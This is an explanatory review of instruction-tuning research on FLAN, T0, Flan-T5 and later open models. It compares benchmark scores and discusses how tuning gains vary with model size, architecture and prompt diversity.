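Google released Flan-T5 in five sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Transformer models*, 2023), so other groups could test it on tasks its creators had not chosen. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other open models, using prompts that contained solved examples for every test below except HumanEval.

| Test | Flan-T5 3B | Flan-T5 11B | Gain over T5 at 11B |
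|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.2 | 54.5 | 29.3 |
| BBH | 40.2 | 43.9 | 13.6 |
| DROP (arithmetic and counting over a passage) | 56.3 | 67.2 | 49.7 |
| CRASS (counterfactual "what if" questions) | 91.2 | 88.3 | 54.7 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MMLU and BBH scores are close to those Iyer and colleagues measured, so Flan-T5's results do not depend on one team's test code. The CRASS result is impressive, but the test has only 275 items and the smaller model's lead could be due to chance. DROP is weaker evidence of transfer because Flan 2022 includes many public reading-comprehension datasets, and DROP may be one of them.

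Flan-T5 averaged 50.8 over the five tests, higher than several chat models with up to 30 billion parameters. But it failed all 164 HumanEval problems, even though its training mixture included program synthesis. The untuned T5 had also failed them all.

Flan-T5's writing was also weak. Chia and colleagues asked the models for emails, arguments, advice and poems, and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 5. Flan-T5 averaged 2.58 for relevance, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT's own answers. When asked to discuss whether ethics should constrain research, it wrote two short sentences. Flan-Alpaca, a model of the same size and family tuned on instructions and answers from GPT-3, scored 3.51 for relevance but only 23.3 on BBH, about 20 points below Flan-T5. The most likely explanation is that most of Flan 2022 consists of academic tasks with short answers, which prepare a model for benchmarks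 better than for open-ended requests.

Problems with answer format appeared in other tests. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) asked for answers as numbers that stood for options, but the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 usually failed to give a number on three datasets, including MNLI and RTE. There was also little room to demonstrate the format in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), which gave Flan-T5 only one solved example per prompt because more would not fit in its context window, the maximum length of input.

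A study of job-market text found that instruction tuning can also slightly reduce performance. In *Enhancing PLM Performance on Labour Market Tasks via Instruction-based Finetuning and Prompt-tuning* (2023), zero-shot Flan-T5 scored 44.5 on a task that involved recognising skills and occupations, while T5 scored 48.1. The researchers suggest that Flan-T5 had learned to classify mainly people and organisations, which interfered with the new categories. Flan-T5 did much better than T5 on question answering (83.4 against 33.8) and entity linking (57.4 against 33.9).

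### A starting point for single-task finetuning

Many users have labelled data for one task and care little about zero-shot scores. They need to know whether Flan-T5 is a better model to finetune than T5. Longpre and colleagues finetuned both on individual datasets for 100,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Five of the datasets were absent from Flan 2022: two for NLI (one clinical), one on negation, one on biomedical research and one on sentence similarity.

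Finetuned Flan-T5 beat finetuned T5 on both held-in and held-out datasets. It also learned faster and usually reached a higher peak score. On some datasets, mostly those with little training data, Flan-T5 did better with no further training than T5 did after finetuning. However, Flan-T5 had already trained on plenty of NLI and question answering, so the held-out datasets were not new kinds of task in T0's sense.

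Instruction tuning takes more computation than finetuning on one task, but Google does it only once, and every later user then needs less finetuning. In Google's announcement, Longpre and colleagues argue that the savings in computation and energy add up over many finetuning runs, and that users may also need less labelled data.

### The collection in later training mixtures

Flan 2022 has stayed in use in new models longer than Flan-T5 has. Developers usually combine it with chat transcripts, mathematics, code and text from other language models, and FLAN's share has fallen as these mixtures have grown. About 100,000 of some 320,000 examples in the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 mixture came from FLAN data, according to *DynamixSFT* (2025). *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 89,982 FLAN prompts among 939,344, chosen to keep the data diverse. The instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, a later model from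 the institute, contains almost exactly the same number of FLAN prompts, but they make up only 4% of the 2.15 million total reported in *Olmo 3* (2025).

FLAN data also appears earlier in training, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that mixes good web text with more specialised material. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN data in its midtraining pool, after text that overlapped with test sets was removed. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), FLAN made up about 17% of the two smaller samples from that pool and 11% of the largest. Olmo 3 reduced the share to 5%. Steerling-8B, introduced in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), followed the OLMo 2 recipe, with FLAN making up 4.3% of the mix.

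The Olmo team kept FLAN because it helped in their tests. In one OLMo 2 experiment, they added one type of data at a time to a base mix of 100,000 instruction examples. Adding FLAN raised BBH from 29.5 to 35.0, the largest gain from any of the eight additions, and MMLU from 50.0 to 51.9. It lowered IFEval, which checks explicit requirements such as the number of paragraphs, from 61.7 to 60.3. Training on data about precise instructions raised IFEval to 74.1 but lowered BBH to 24.7. FLAN's academic tasks therefore still help on academic tests, but they do not teach a model to satisfy detailed requests.

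*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) found almost no benefit from FLAN in midtraining. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, made FLAN 5% of the midtraining data, and then finetuned on code, mathematics, science questions or general instructions. In the largest model, FLAN changed the loss on these target tasks by at most 0.002, whereas adding code reduced the loss on Python by 0.286. These models were much smaller than Olmo 3, and the final finetuning may have taught them whatever FLAN would have added. Still, the result makes it doubtful that FLAN data helps every model at every stage.

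Researchers also use the collection to study training data. *TRIM* (2025) selects useful training data from a pool of 270,679 examples, 100,000 of which come from the collection. The collection also reaches some models indirectly. The Olmo 3 preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, contains FLAN prompts, and *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reuses 14,486 of these pairs.

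Flan-T5 scores well below recent small models. The table compares Chia and colleagues' scores for Flan-T5 with the Olmo team's scores for open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test procedures differed, so only the large gaps are informative.

| Model | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B (2022) | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| Flan-T5 11B (2022) | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 61.6 | 43.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.2 |
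| Qwen 3 8B | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B Instruct | 83.6 | 85.6 |

The best of these models leads the larger Flan-T5 by about 29 points on MMLU and 42 on BBH. Besides the differences in instruction tuning, the newer models had far more pretraining, and Olmo 3 went through preference training and reinforcement learning after its instruction tuning. Even so, on BBH, Flan-T5 11B roughly matches OLMo 2 7B, which came out more than two years later.

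## How do the gains change with model size?

Within one family of models, a larger instruction-tuned model nearly always scores higher than a smaller one, but the gain from tuning changes less predictably with size. The gain grew with size in the T5 family, whose untuned models score close to chance on many tests even at 11 billion parameters. It was much smaller in the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which did well without tuning. Among models from 2024 onwards, the gain shrinks with size on some tests and grows on others.

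### Measuring the gain at a given size

For a pretrained model with *N* parameters, let *U*(*N*) be its score without instruction tuning and *T*(*N*) its score after it. The gain is

*G*(*N*) = *T*(*N*) − *U*(*N*)

and the change in the gain between a smaller size *N*₁ and a larger size *N*₂ is

*G*(*N*₂) − *G*(*N*₁) = [*T*(*N*₂) − *T*(*N*₁)] − [*U*(*N*₂) − *U*(*N*₁)]

The gain from instruction tuning is the tuned model's score minus the untuned model's score, so it grows with model size only if the tuned score rises faster than the untuned one. A study that tests only tuned models does not show whether this happens, because it leaves out how the untuned score changes with size.

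Suppose three models of different sizes take a test with four options per question. These figures are invented.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned score | 25 | 27 | 70 |
| Tuned score | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| Gain | 15 | 28 | 10 |
| Gain as a share of the most possible | 20% | 38% | 33% |

The tuned score keeps rising with model size, while the gain rises and then falls. The last row divides the gain by 100 − *U*(*N*), the most that tuning could have added. By that measure, the large model benefits more than the small one, although it gains fewer points.

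Chance-level scores cause a different problem at the lower end. Two untuned models that both score 25 may have learned very different amounts in pretraining, if neither can yet use what it learned to choose among the options. Tuning can then reveal this difference, and the larger model will appear to have gained more.

### FLAN at five sizes

Wei and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models at 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They tuned on the same seven clusters (about 40 datasets) as in their experiment on the number of clusters, and again held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering.

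Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning substantially improved average performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at the three smaller sizes they tested, all 8 billion or below. They suspect that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. They tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show where in that range tuning starts to help.

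The average covers 15 datasets, and their scores may not all have changed in the same way. At 137 billion parameters, tuning helps a great deal with NLI and hardly at all with commonsense reasoning. Small models' scores also had little room to fall on some of the tests. Even GPT-3 scores near chance on ANLI, so an untuned model with 422 million parameters can't have scored far above chance. The losses more likely came from easier datasets such as StoryCloze, or from open questions such as those in TriviaQA, where a score can fall to zero.

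If the untuned baseline models were tested with GPT-3's prompts, as in FLAN's main results, each gain also includes the effect of the change in prompt, which may itself depend on model size.

### T0 at 3 and 11 billion parameters

T0 comes in only two sizes, but Webson and colleagues give the median score of both on every held-out dataset.

| Test set | Chance | T5+LM 11B, untuned | T0 3B | T0 11B | Rise from 3B to 11B |
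|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 9.6 |
| COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 15.9 |
| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 28.6 |
| RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 17.1 |
| WSC | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 10.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 6.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 9.1 |
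| WiC | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 6.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 6.1 |
| Average | 41.7 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 62.5 | 10.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter T0 scores 8.4 points higher on average than an untuned model almost four times its size, which is good evidence that tuning helped it. In contrast, tuning made FLAN's models of 2 and 8 billion parameters worse.

The 8.4 points are not the gain at 3 billion parameters, which can't be calculated exactly because the results don't include the untuned model, T5+LM, at that size. Guessing would average 41.7 across the eleven datasets, and the untuned 11-billion-parameter model scores only 1.5 points higher. If the untuned 3-billion-parameter model scores between the two, its gain from tuning is between 8.4 and 9.9 points, compared with 19.3 at 11 billion parameters.

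The two gains would be equal only if the smaller model averaged 32.3 before tuning, more than nine points below random guessing. That is very unlikely because rank classification always picks one of the permitted answers. On these tests, the gain therefore roughly doubled from the smaller model to the larger.

Nearly all of the smaller T0's lead in average score over the untuned model comes from five datasets, and two of them, COPA and StoryCloze, supply 61% of it. The smaller T0 scores within a point of chance on Winogrande, WiC and all three rounds of ANLI, and 2.5 points above chance on HellaSwag. Its score of 50.0 on CB, another of the five, is hard to interpret because a model can beat chance by favouring the most common of CB's three labels.

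At 3 billion parameters, T0 transfers well to easy sentence completion and moderately to easy NLI. On the six datasets where this smaller model is at or near chance, only the larger model makes progress, scoring 6 to 11 points higher. Webson and colleagues also recast WinoGender, a set of sentence pairs that differ in the gender of one pronoun, as an entailment test. The median scores are 69.4 for the smaller model and 84.3 for the larger, a gain similar to the one on RTE.

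Scores on StoryCloze are close to the maximum, so the gain in points understates the improvement. The larger model leads by only 9.6 points, but its error rate is 5.3%, compared with 14.9% for the smaller model, a reduction of almost two-thirds.

Model size mattered more than template variety. The 11-billion-parameter model trained with only one template per dataset averaged 57.3, almost six points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the full set.

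### Flan-T5: five sizes and eight task counts

Longpre and colleagues varied model size and the number of training tasks together. They tuned each of five sizes of T5+LM, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the whole collection, producing 40 tuned models. (The paper gives the full task count as 1,836 in some places and 1,873 in others.) Every selection included the eight held-in tasks, so the team could measure how well a model maintained its performance on them as other tasks were added.

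Scores on MMLU, which was held out, rose log-linearly with the number of tasks. For a model of fixed size, that means

*S*(*k*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *k*

where *k* is the number of training tasks and *b* is the number of points that each doubling adds. If *b* were 2, going from 8 tasks to 16 would add two points, and so would going from 918 to 1,836. The first step takes eight new tasks and the second takes 918. The full range from 8 to 1,836 is about 7.8 doublings, which at that slope would be worth almost 16 points. The line can't continue indefinitely, since a score can't exceed 100, and each additional task is worth less than the one before.

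Only the smallest model reached its best MMLU score before the full collection of 1,836 tasks. The next size up was still improving at that point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the largest models could benefit from thousands more tasks.

The held-in scores, by contrast, peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. The initial rise suggests that training on other tasks helps with the eight held-in ones. The later decline probably happens because those eight make up a shrinking share of the training, which hurts larger models less.

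Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tasks is a crude measure of variety. By their count, 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks also appear in Super-NaturalInstructions, so a random selection consists mostly of tasks in that collection's style. The slope might be steeper if each doubling added more new sources. They also warn that a model may saturate if too many tasks come from one source, and that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help unless the new ones are good and varied.

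Since the grid starts at eight tasks, it describes tuned scores and not gains.

### Tk-Instruct: exchanging tasks for parameters

Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, a T5-based model, on Super-NaturalInstructions and found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of both model size and the number of training tasks. They tested it on 119 English tasks of kinds left out of training. The prompts contained a definition of the task and two solved examples, so this was a few-shot test. The models wrote their answers freely and were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

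| Pretrained model | Training tasks | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| T5 780M | 757 | 48.0 |
| T5 3B | 128 | 48.4 |
| T5 3B | 757 | 54.3 |
| T5 11B | 757 | 62.0 |
| T5+LM 11B, untuned | 0 | 30.2 |

The first two rows are nearly equal. Under this recipe, training on about six times as many tasks made up for having about a quarter of the parameters.

In the table, increasing the number of tasks from 128 to 757 added 5.9 points at 3 billion parameters, or about 2.3 per doubling. With 757 tasks, increasing the model size from 780 million parameters to 3 billion added 6.3 points, or about 3.2 per doubling, and increasing it from 3 billion to 11 billion added 7.7, or about 4.1 per doubling. Greater size still improved results at the top of the range. Wang and colleagues point out that this contradicts a claim by Xu and colleagues, from the same year, that size has little impact once the number of training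 tasks is extremely large.

More examples of the same tasks did not help in the same way, as performance levelled off at 64 per task. Wang and colleagues warn that using more risks overfitting to the training tasks. The number of examples would therefore be a poor substitute for the number of tasks in the log-linear formula.

The gain at 11 billion parameters is 31.8 points. The untuned model scored barely higher than a trivial method that copies the answer from one of the solved examples, which scores 28.5. The gain probably grew with size for T0, but this is less certain here because it assumes that smaller untuned models also score around 30. A model that writes freely can score far below the copying method, for instance by returning nothing. If the untuned 780-million-parameter model scored about 16, its gain would equal that of the largest model.

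### Flan data in models up to 540 billion parameters

*Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports tuned and untuned scores for the same model at more than one size, which the Flan-T5 grid lacks. The first two groups in the table are held out from the Flan data, and the last two are held in.

| Tests | T5 780M, untuned → tuned | Gain | T5 11B, untuned → tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
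| MMLU | 25.1 → 44.7 | 19.6 | 26.1 → 52.6 | 26.5 |
| BBH | 27.7 → 34.7 | 7.0 | 29.5 → 45.6 | 16.1 |
| Reasoning (4 tasks) | 11.9 → 22.2 | 10.3 | 21.4 → 46.3 | 24.9 |
| Question answering (4 tasks) | 36.4 → 64.6 | 28.2 | 47.4 → 80.4 | 33.0 |

The gain is larger at 11 billion parameters in every group. This is the clearest evidence that the gain, and not just the score, grows with size in the T5 family. On MMLU, the untuned model scores close to 25 at both sizes, so nearly all the increase in the tuned score comes from a larger gain. The rising MMLU scores in Longpre and colleagues' grid probably also reflect rising gains, at least between these two sizes.

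Held-in reasoning is a better test of whether the gain can keep growing once the untuned model improves. Between the two sizes, the untuned score rose by 9.5 points and the tuned score by 24.1.

Some of the gain depends on how the models are prompted to answer. When prompted to reason before answering, the untuned models scored 15.3 and 19.1 on MMLU, well below the 25 expected from guessing, presumably because they often failed to choose any of the four options. Tuning raised these scores to 38.9 and 47.9, but the part of each gain up to 25 requires no knowledge of the subject.

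The pattern changes with PaLM, a decoder-only model with 540 billion parameters. The next table shows the average across all the tests, where 80 of the 88 tasks come from MMLU and BBH.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on Flan data | Gain | Share of the most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 780M | 25.7 | 42.0 | 16.3 | 22% |
| T5 11B | 27.7 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 33% |
| PaLM 540B | 66.2 | 70.3 | 4.1 | 12% |

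Flan-PaLM has by far the highest score and the smallest gain. The maximum possible score explains only part of this, since PaLM still had almost 34 points to gain and tuning added about an eighth of them. PaLM also differs from T5 in architecture and pretraining text as well as size. Still, the three rows fit a simple account in which the gain grows with size while the untuned model can't do the tests, and shrinks once pretraining alone is enough for most of them. FLAN's gain was still positive at 137 billion parameters, but the untuned model did poorly on many of its tests.

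An average can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others at a single model size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM with solved examples whose labels were unrelated to their meaning, so the models had to work out the rule from the examples. At 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised the score by 28 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and lowered it by 23 points on SUBJ, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective. Each score is based on only 100 items, but both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

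Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of size because a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* includes one with 26 billion parameters that needs no more computation per token than the 780-million-parameter T5. Another instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM with less than 30% of the computation. A graph of gains against computation would therefore look quite different from a graph of gains against parameters.

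### Gains across sizes in recent models

Recent studies mostly compare the public "base" and "instruct" versions of a model. Instruct versions have usually gone through preference training, and often reinforcement learning, in addition to instruction tuning, so the gain reflects their combined effect. Outsiders also usually can't tell which tasks the developers trained on.

In both model families that *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) tested at two sizes on Polish exams, the larger model gained less from tuning. Llama 3 gained 3.45 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.82 at 70 billion. Yi 1.5 gained 0.53 at 9 billion and 0.33 at 34 billion, which is almost no difference. The effect of tuning differed more between two releases of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model than between the two sizes in either family. Tuning lowered the first release's score by 1.77 points and raised a later one's by 0.67.

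*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On the mathematics problems in Math-500, the gain for Llama 3 fell from 38.2 points at 3 billion parameters (29.0 to 67.2) to 7.2 at 70 billion (52.6 to 59.8). A lack of room to improve can't explain the smaller gain, because the 70-billion-parameter base model was 47 points below the maximum score. Kimi-K2, the trillion-parameter model, had much less room, since its base version already scored 93.8, and its instruct version scored 94.2.

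Factors other than model size also affect these comparisons. The tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the tuned 70-billion-parameter one, so the two were almost certainly not trained in the same way. Munjal and colleagues also started base models' attempts from several likely first tokens, but sampled instruct models' attempts at random. Using a second marking program halved the 70-billion-parameter Llama's gain to 3.6 points and shrank a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's loss from 10.8 points to 0.8.

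The decline did not appear on every test either. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, tuning lowered Qwen 3's score by 12.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, raised it by 4.8 at 8 billion and lowered it by 9.9 at 14 billion.

Small models can benefit from instruction tuning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on identifying what a user's request is for. Tuning improved scores in all six matched pairs, by 0.012 to 0.095. The tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.632, ahead of the untuned 7-billion-parameter version at 0.600. Below 9 billion parameters, tuning raised scores more than a moderate increase in size did, so FLAN's losses in that range are not a general property of small models.

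The benefit is less certain for the smallest models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) studied BabyLMs, which are very small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Instruction tuning somewhat improved their results after further finetuning on particular tasks, but the improvement was less apparent in zero-shot tests. However, those tests covered grammar and specific facts, not instructions or conversation.

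For code, the effect of size depends on the model family. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared base and instruct versions item by item. The two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder differed significantly at most sizes and on most benchmarks, while the differences for DeepSeek-Coder faded as the models grew. On SAFIM, where a model fills in a missing piece of a program, the base versions did better across all the models tested. This resembles FLAN's results on sentence completion, a task already close to pretraining.

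In contrast, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that tuning helped the larger Qwen models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but not the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. It tested whether a model's most probable next token was the answer that fitted the context. An uneven baseline may explain some of this pattern. Untuned Qwen 2.5 scored 74.5% at 32 billion parameters but only 54.0% at 72 billion, so the largest model had far more room to improve.

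The same study shows how much accuracy can depend on the prompt. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 Instruct with and without its chat template, the standard layout for messages to such a model. The template raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 91.0% on multiple-choice questions in English, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version with symbols. Testing only without the template would therefore have understated the tuned model's accuracy on the symbol version by 47 percentage points, more than any of the gains from tuning in these recent studies.

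## Why did tuning hurt small models in one study and help them in another?

Instruction tuning made FLAN's models worse on unseen tasks at 8 billion parameters and below, but it improved T0 at 3 billion and Flan-T5 at sizes down to 80 million. The T0 paper noted the conflict with FLAN and suggested two possible causes, differences in the pretrained model and in the variety of the prompts, but left the question to later work.

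Later experiments count heavily against the FLAN paper's explanation that small models run out of capacity. The type of pretrained model affects how much tuning helps, but tuning has also improved small models of FLAN's type. The results probably conflict partly because FLAN's untuned models had more ability to lose than T0's did.

### Do the training tasks fill up a small model?

Wei and colleagues conjectured that learning the roughly 40 training tasks takes up all of a small model's capacity, which leaves it worse at new tasks. A larger model would have enough capacity left to also learn to follow instructions, and it could apply that skill to new tasks.

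If this explanation were right, a smaller model trained on more tasks should do even worse. But Longpre and colleagues found that the MMLU score of the 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 was still rising as they added the last of the 1,836 tasks, even though the model had about 1,500 times fewer parameters per training task than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model.

The table shows scores from *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* for models tuned on that collection. The prompts contained solved examples.

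| Model | MMLU, untuned → tuned | Gain | BBH, untuned → tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 80M | 26.7 → 28.7 | 2.0 | 26.7 → 29.1 | 2.4 |
| T5 250M | 25.7 → 35.6 | 9.9 | 27.7 → 30.3 | 2.6 |
| T5 3B | 25.3 → 50.3 | 25.0 | 27.4 → 40.2 | 12.8 |
| PaLM 8B | 24.3 → 49.3 | 25.0 | 30.8 → 36.4 | 5.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1 → 59.6 | 4.5 | 37.4 → 47.5 | 10.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter PaLM is the strongest evidence because it is the same size as one of FLAN's models, and both are decoder-only models trained to predict the next word. PaLM was tuned on about 46 times as many tasks and still improved on both held-out benchmarks, so forty tasks can't be enough to use up the capacity of a model of this kind and size. The comparison isn't exact, though, because FLAN's held-out tests were different and PaLM had scored at chance on MMLU before tuning.

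The mixture-of-experts models in the same paper provide another check. Every other layer has 64 or 128 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network sends each token to one or two of them. If a lack of parameters were the bottleneck, adding experts should help a great deal.

Adding parameters without adding computation per token helped only a little. The tuned 780-million-parameter T5 averaged 42.0 across the 88 test tasks. A mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and the same computation per token averaged 43.5, while two with 9.2 billion averaged 44.5 and 46.4. How a model chose experts evidently mattered more than their total size. The researchers also found that the benefit of extra experts levelled off, and that adding tasks improved performance more than adding experts. Since each token uses only a small part of a mixture-of-experts model, these results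 are indirect evidence about capacity in ordinary models.

The paper's main result is that mixture-of-experts models gain more from instruction tuning than ordinary models do. The highest-scoring mixture-of-experts model gained 45.2 points on average, compared with 6.6 for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. However, it started from 0.0 on BBH, where the untuned T5 models scored 27 to 30, presumably because its answers weren't in a form that the exact-match scoring accepted. BBH alone accounts for about 14 of the 45 points. On MMLU, it started at 25.5 and PaLM at 55.1, so the difference in gains reflects the models' scores before tuning more than what they learned from it.

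*CLASS-IT* found no clear zero-shot benefit from tuning its BabyLMs, which are decoder-only models of 100 million and 140 million parameters. The researchers pretrained the models on about 91 million words, repeated eight times, then tuned them on transcribed conversations and on questions about Simple Wikipedia articles. They suggest that tuning at this scale may bias a model towards the tuned tasks at the expense of general language ability.

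This resembles the capacity conjecture, but the amount of tuning may matter more than the size of the model. About a fifth of all the words these models processed came from tuning, whereas FLAN's tuning data was only about 0.01% of the size of its pretraining corpus.

### Architecture and pretraining objective

Webson and colleagues' first suggestion was that T5 is a better model to tune than LaMDA-PT, the pretrained model behind FLAN. T5 is an encoder-decoder pretrained on masked spans, while LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model pretrained on next-word prediction, so comparing T0 with FLAN cannot separate the effects of architecture and pretraining objective.

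Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, separated the effects of architecture and pretraining objective by pretraining six models. They worked for BigScience, the collaboration behind T0, and are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built Tk-Instruct. The models used three architectures: an ordinary decoder, an encoder-decoder, and a non-causal decoder, which is a single stack where every position in the input can draw on the whole input. The BigScience team trained each architecture once on a form of next-word prediction and once on masked spans.

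Wang and colleagues pretrained six models on 168 billion tokens of C4 each. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, so that all six used roughly equal computation. They then tuned each model on 13 billion tokens of T0's training data. They tested the models on T0's eleven held-out datasets with T0's prompts, and on about 30 datasets with prompts in the style of those OpenAI wrote for GPT-3.

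| Architecture and pretraining objective | T0 tests, untuned → tuned | GPT-3-style tests, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder, next word | 42.4 → 51.4 | 44.2 → 50.4 |
| Non-causal decoder, next word | 41.8 → 54.0 | 43.5 → 48.9 |
| Encoder-decoder, next word | 41.7 → 45.8 | 39.9 → 44.2 |
| Ordinary decoder, masked spans | – → 50.3 | – → 47.1 |
| Non-causal decoder, masked spans | – → 55.2 | – → 51.0 |
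| Encoder-decoder, masked spans | – → 60.6 | – → 51.3 |
| Chance level | 41.7 | 32.9 |

The dashes mark models that Wang and colleagues considered unsuitable for prompting before tuning. In an earlier check, models trained on masked spans had scored close to chance.

The best combination of architecture and training objective depends on whether tuning follows. Before tuning, the ordinary decoder trained on next-word prediction did best. After tuning, the encoder-decoder trained on masked spans, the combination T5 uses, led it by 9.2 points on T0's tests but only 0.9 on the other tests. This lead required both features. The encoder-decoder trained on next-word prediction came last on both sets of tests, and training on masked spans slightly lowered the ordinary decoder's scores.

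A follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the pretraining objective matters. They gave the ordinary decoder another 51 billion tokens of pretraining before tuning. The tuned model scored 52.1 on T0's tests when the extra pretraining was more next-word prediction, and 54.9 when it was masked-span training as a non-causal decoder. Letting the model draw on the whole input only during tuning made no difference, with a score of 52.0.

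T0's developers also checked whether it had benefited from T5+LM's extra pretraining on continuing text. In early versions of their models, adding this step before tuning raised three of six scores and lowered the other three, with no change larger than 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to explain why T0 succeeded where FLAN's small models failed.

The most relevant result for FLAN is in the first row of the table. That model had FLAN's architecture and objective, and its size was between those of two FLAN models that got worse, yet it gained 9.0 points on T0's tests and 6.2 on the others. Architecture and objective can explain why T0 gained so much, but not why FLAN's small models got worse. However, the model in the first row had processed far less text than LaMDA-PT's corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens, so it may have had less ability for tuning to damage.

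Tuning also helped small models in another decoder-only family. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) extended T0's prompt collection to 46 languages and used it to tune BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. Tuning improved zero-shot performance on held-out tasks even at 560 million parameters, and the gain grew with size up to 176 billion.

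They also tuned mT5, the multilingual version of T5, to produce mT0. They report that the 13-billion-parameter mT0 outperformed BLOOMZ, the tuned version of the largest BLOOM model. With English prompts, mT0 led 81.4 to 72.5 on one sentence-completion dataset and 70.5 to 60.1 on coreference, but trailed 48.2 to 53.0 on natural language inference (NLI). Sutawika and colleagues attribute mT0's lead to its architecture, masked-span training and longer pretraining (a trillion tokens, compared with BLOOM's 366 billion), but their comparison cannot separate these causes.

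### Prompt diversity and prompt types

The second explanation Webson and colleagues suggested was that T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. Training on more templates per dataset raised T0's scores, but even one template per dataset could improve substantially on the untuned model. However, that experiment used an 11-billion-parameter T5, and a small decoder might depend more on varied prompts.

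When comparing training collections, Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM on FLAN's 2021 data. It scored 41.4% on zero-shot MMLU, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so FLAN's templates can help a small model, at least one descended from T5. The next table compares this result with the others for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Type of pretrained model | Tuned on FLAN's 2021 data | Tuned on T0's data or a larger mixture based partly on it |
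|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, next word | Worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion | Better in Wang and colleagues' 4.8-billion model, BLOOM from 560 million, and PaLM at 8 billion |
| T5 | Better on MMLU at 3 billion | Better in T0 at 3 billion and Flan-T5 from 80 million |

Tuning hurt only the small decoder-only models trained on FLAN's data. Small decoders may need more varied prompts than T5 does, which would mean that the two factors Webson and colleagues suggested act together. But the studies behind these four combinations also used different tests, so the pattern is only suggestive. The T5 model tuned on FLAN's data had an advantage on MMLU, because its training data included question-answering datasets that Wei and colleagues had held out of their size experiment.

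The mixture of prompt types probably does not explain the difference. T0 and the main FLAN models were both trained on zero-shot prompts, so few-shot prompts cannot explain why their results differ. Few-shot prompts may have raised the scores of Flan-T5 and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, but Wang and colleagues' 4.8-billion-parameter decoder improved without them.

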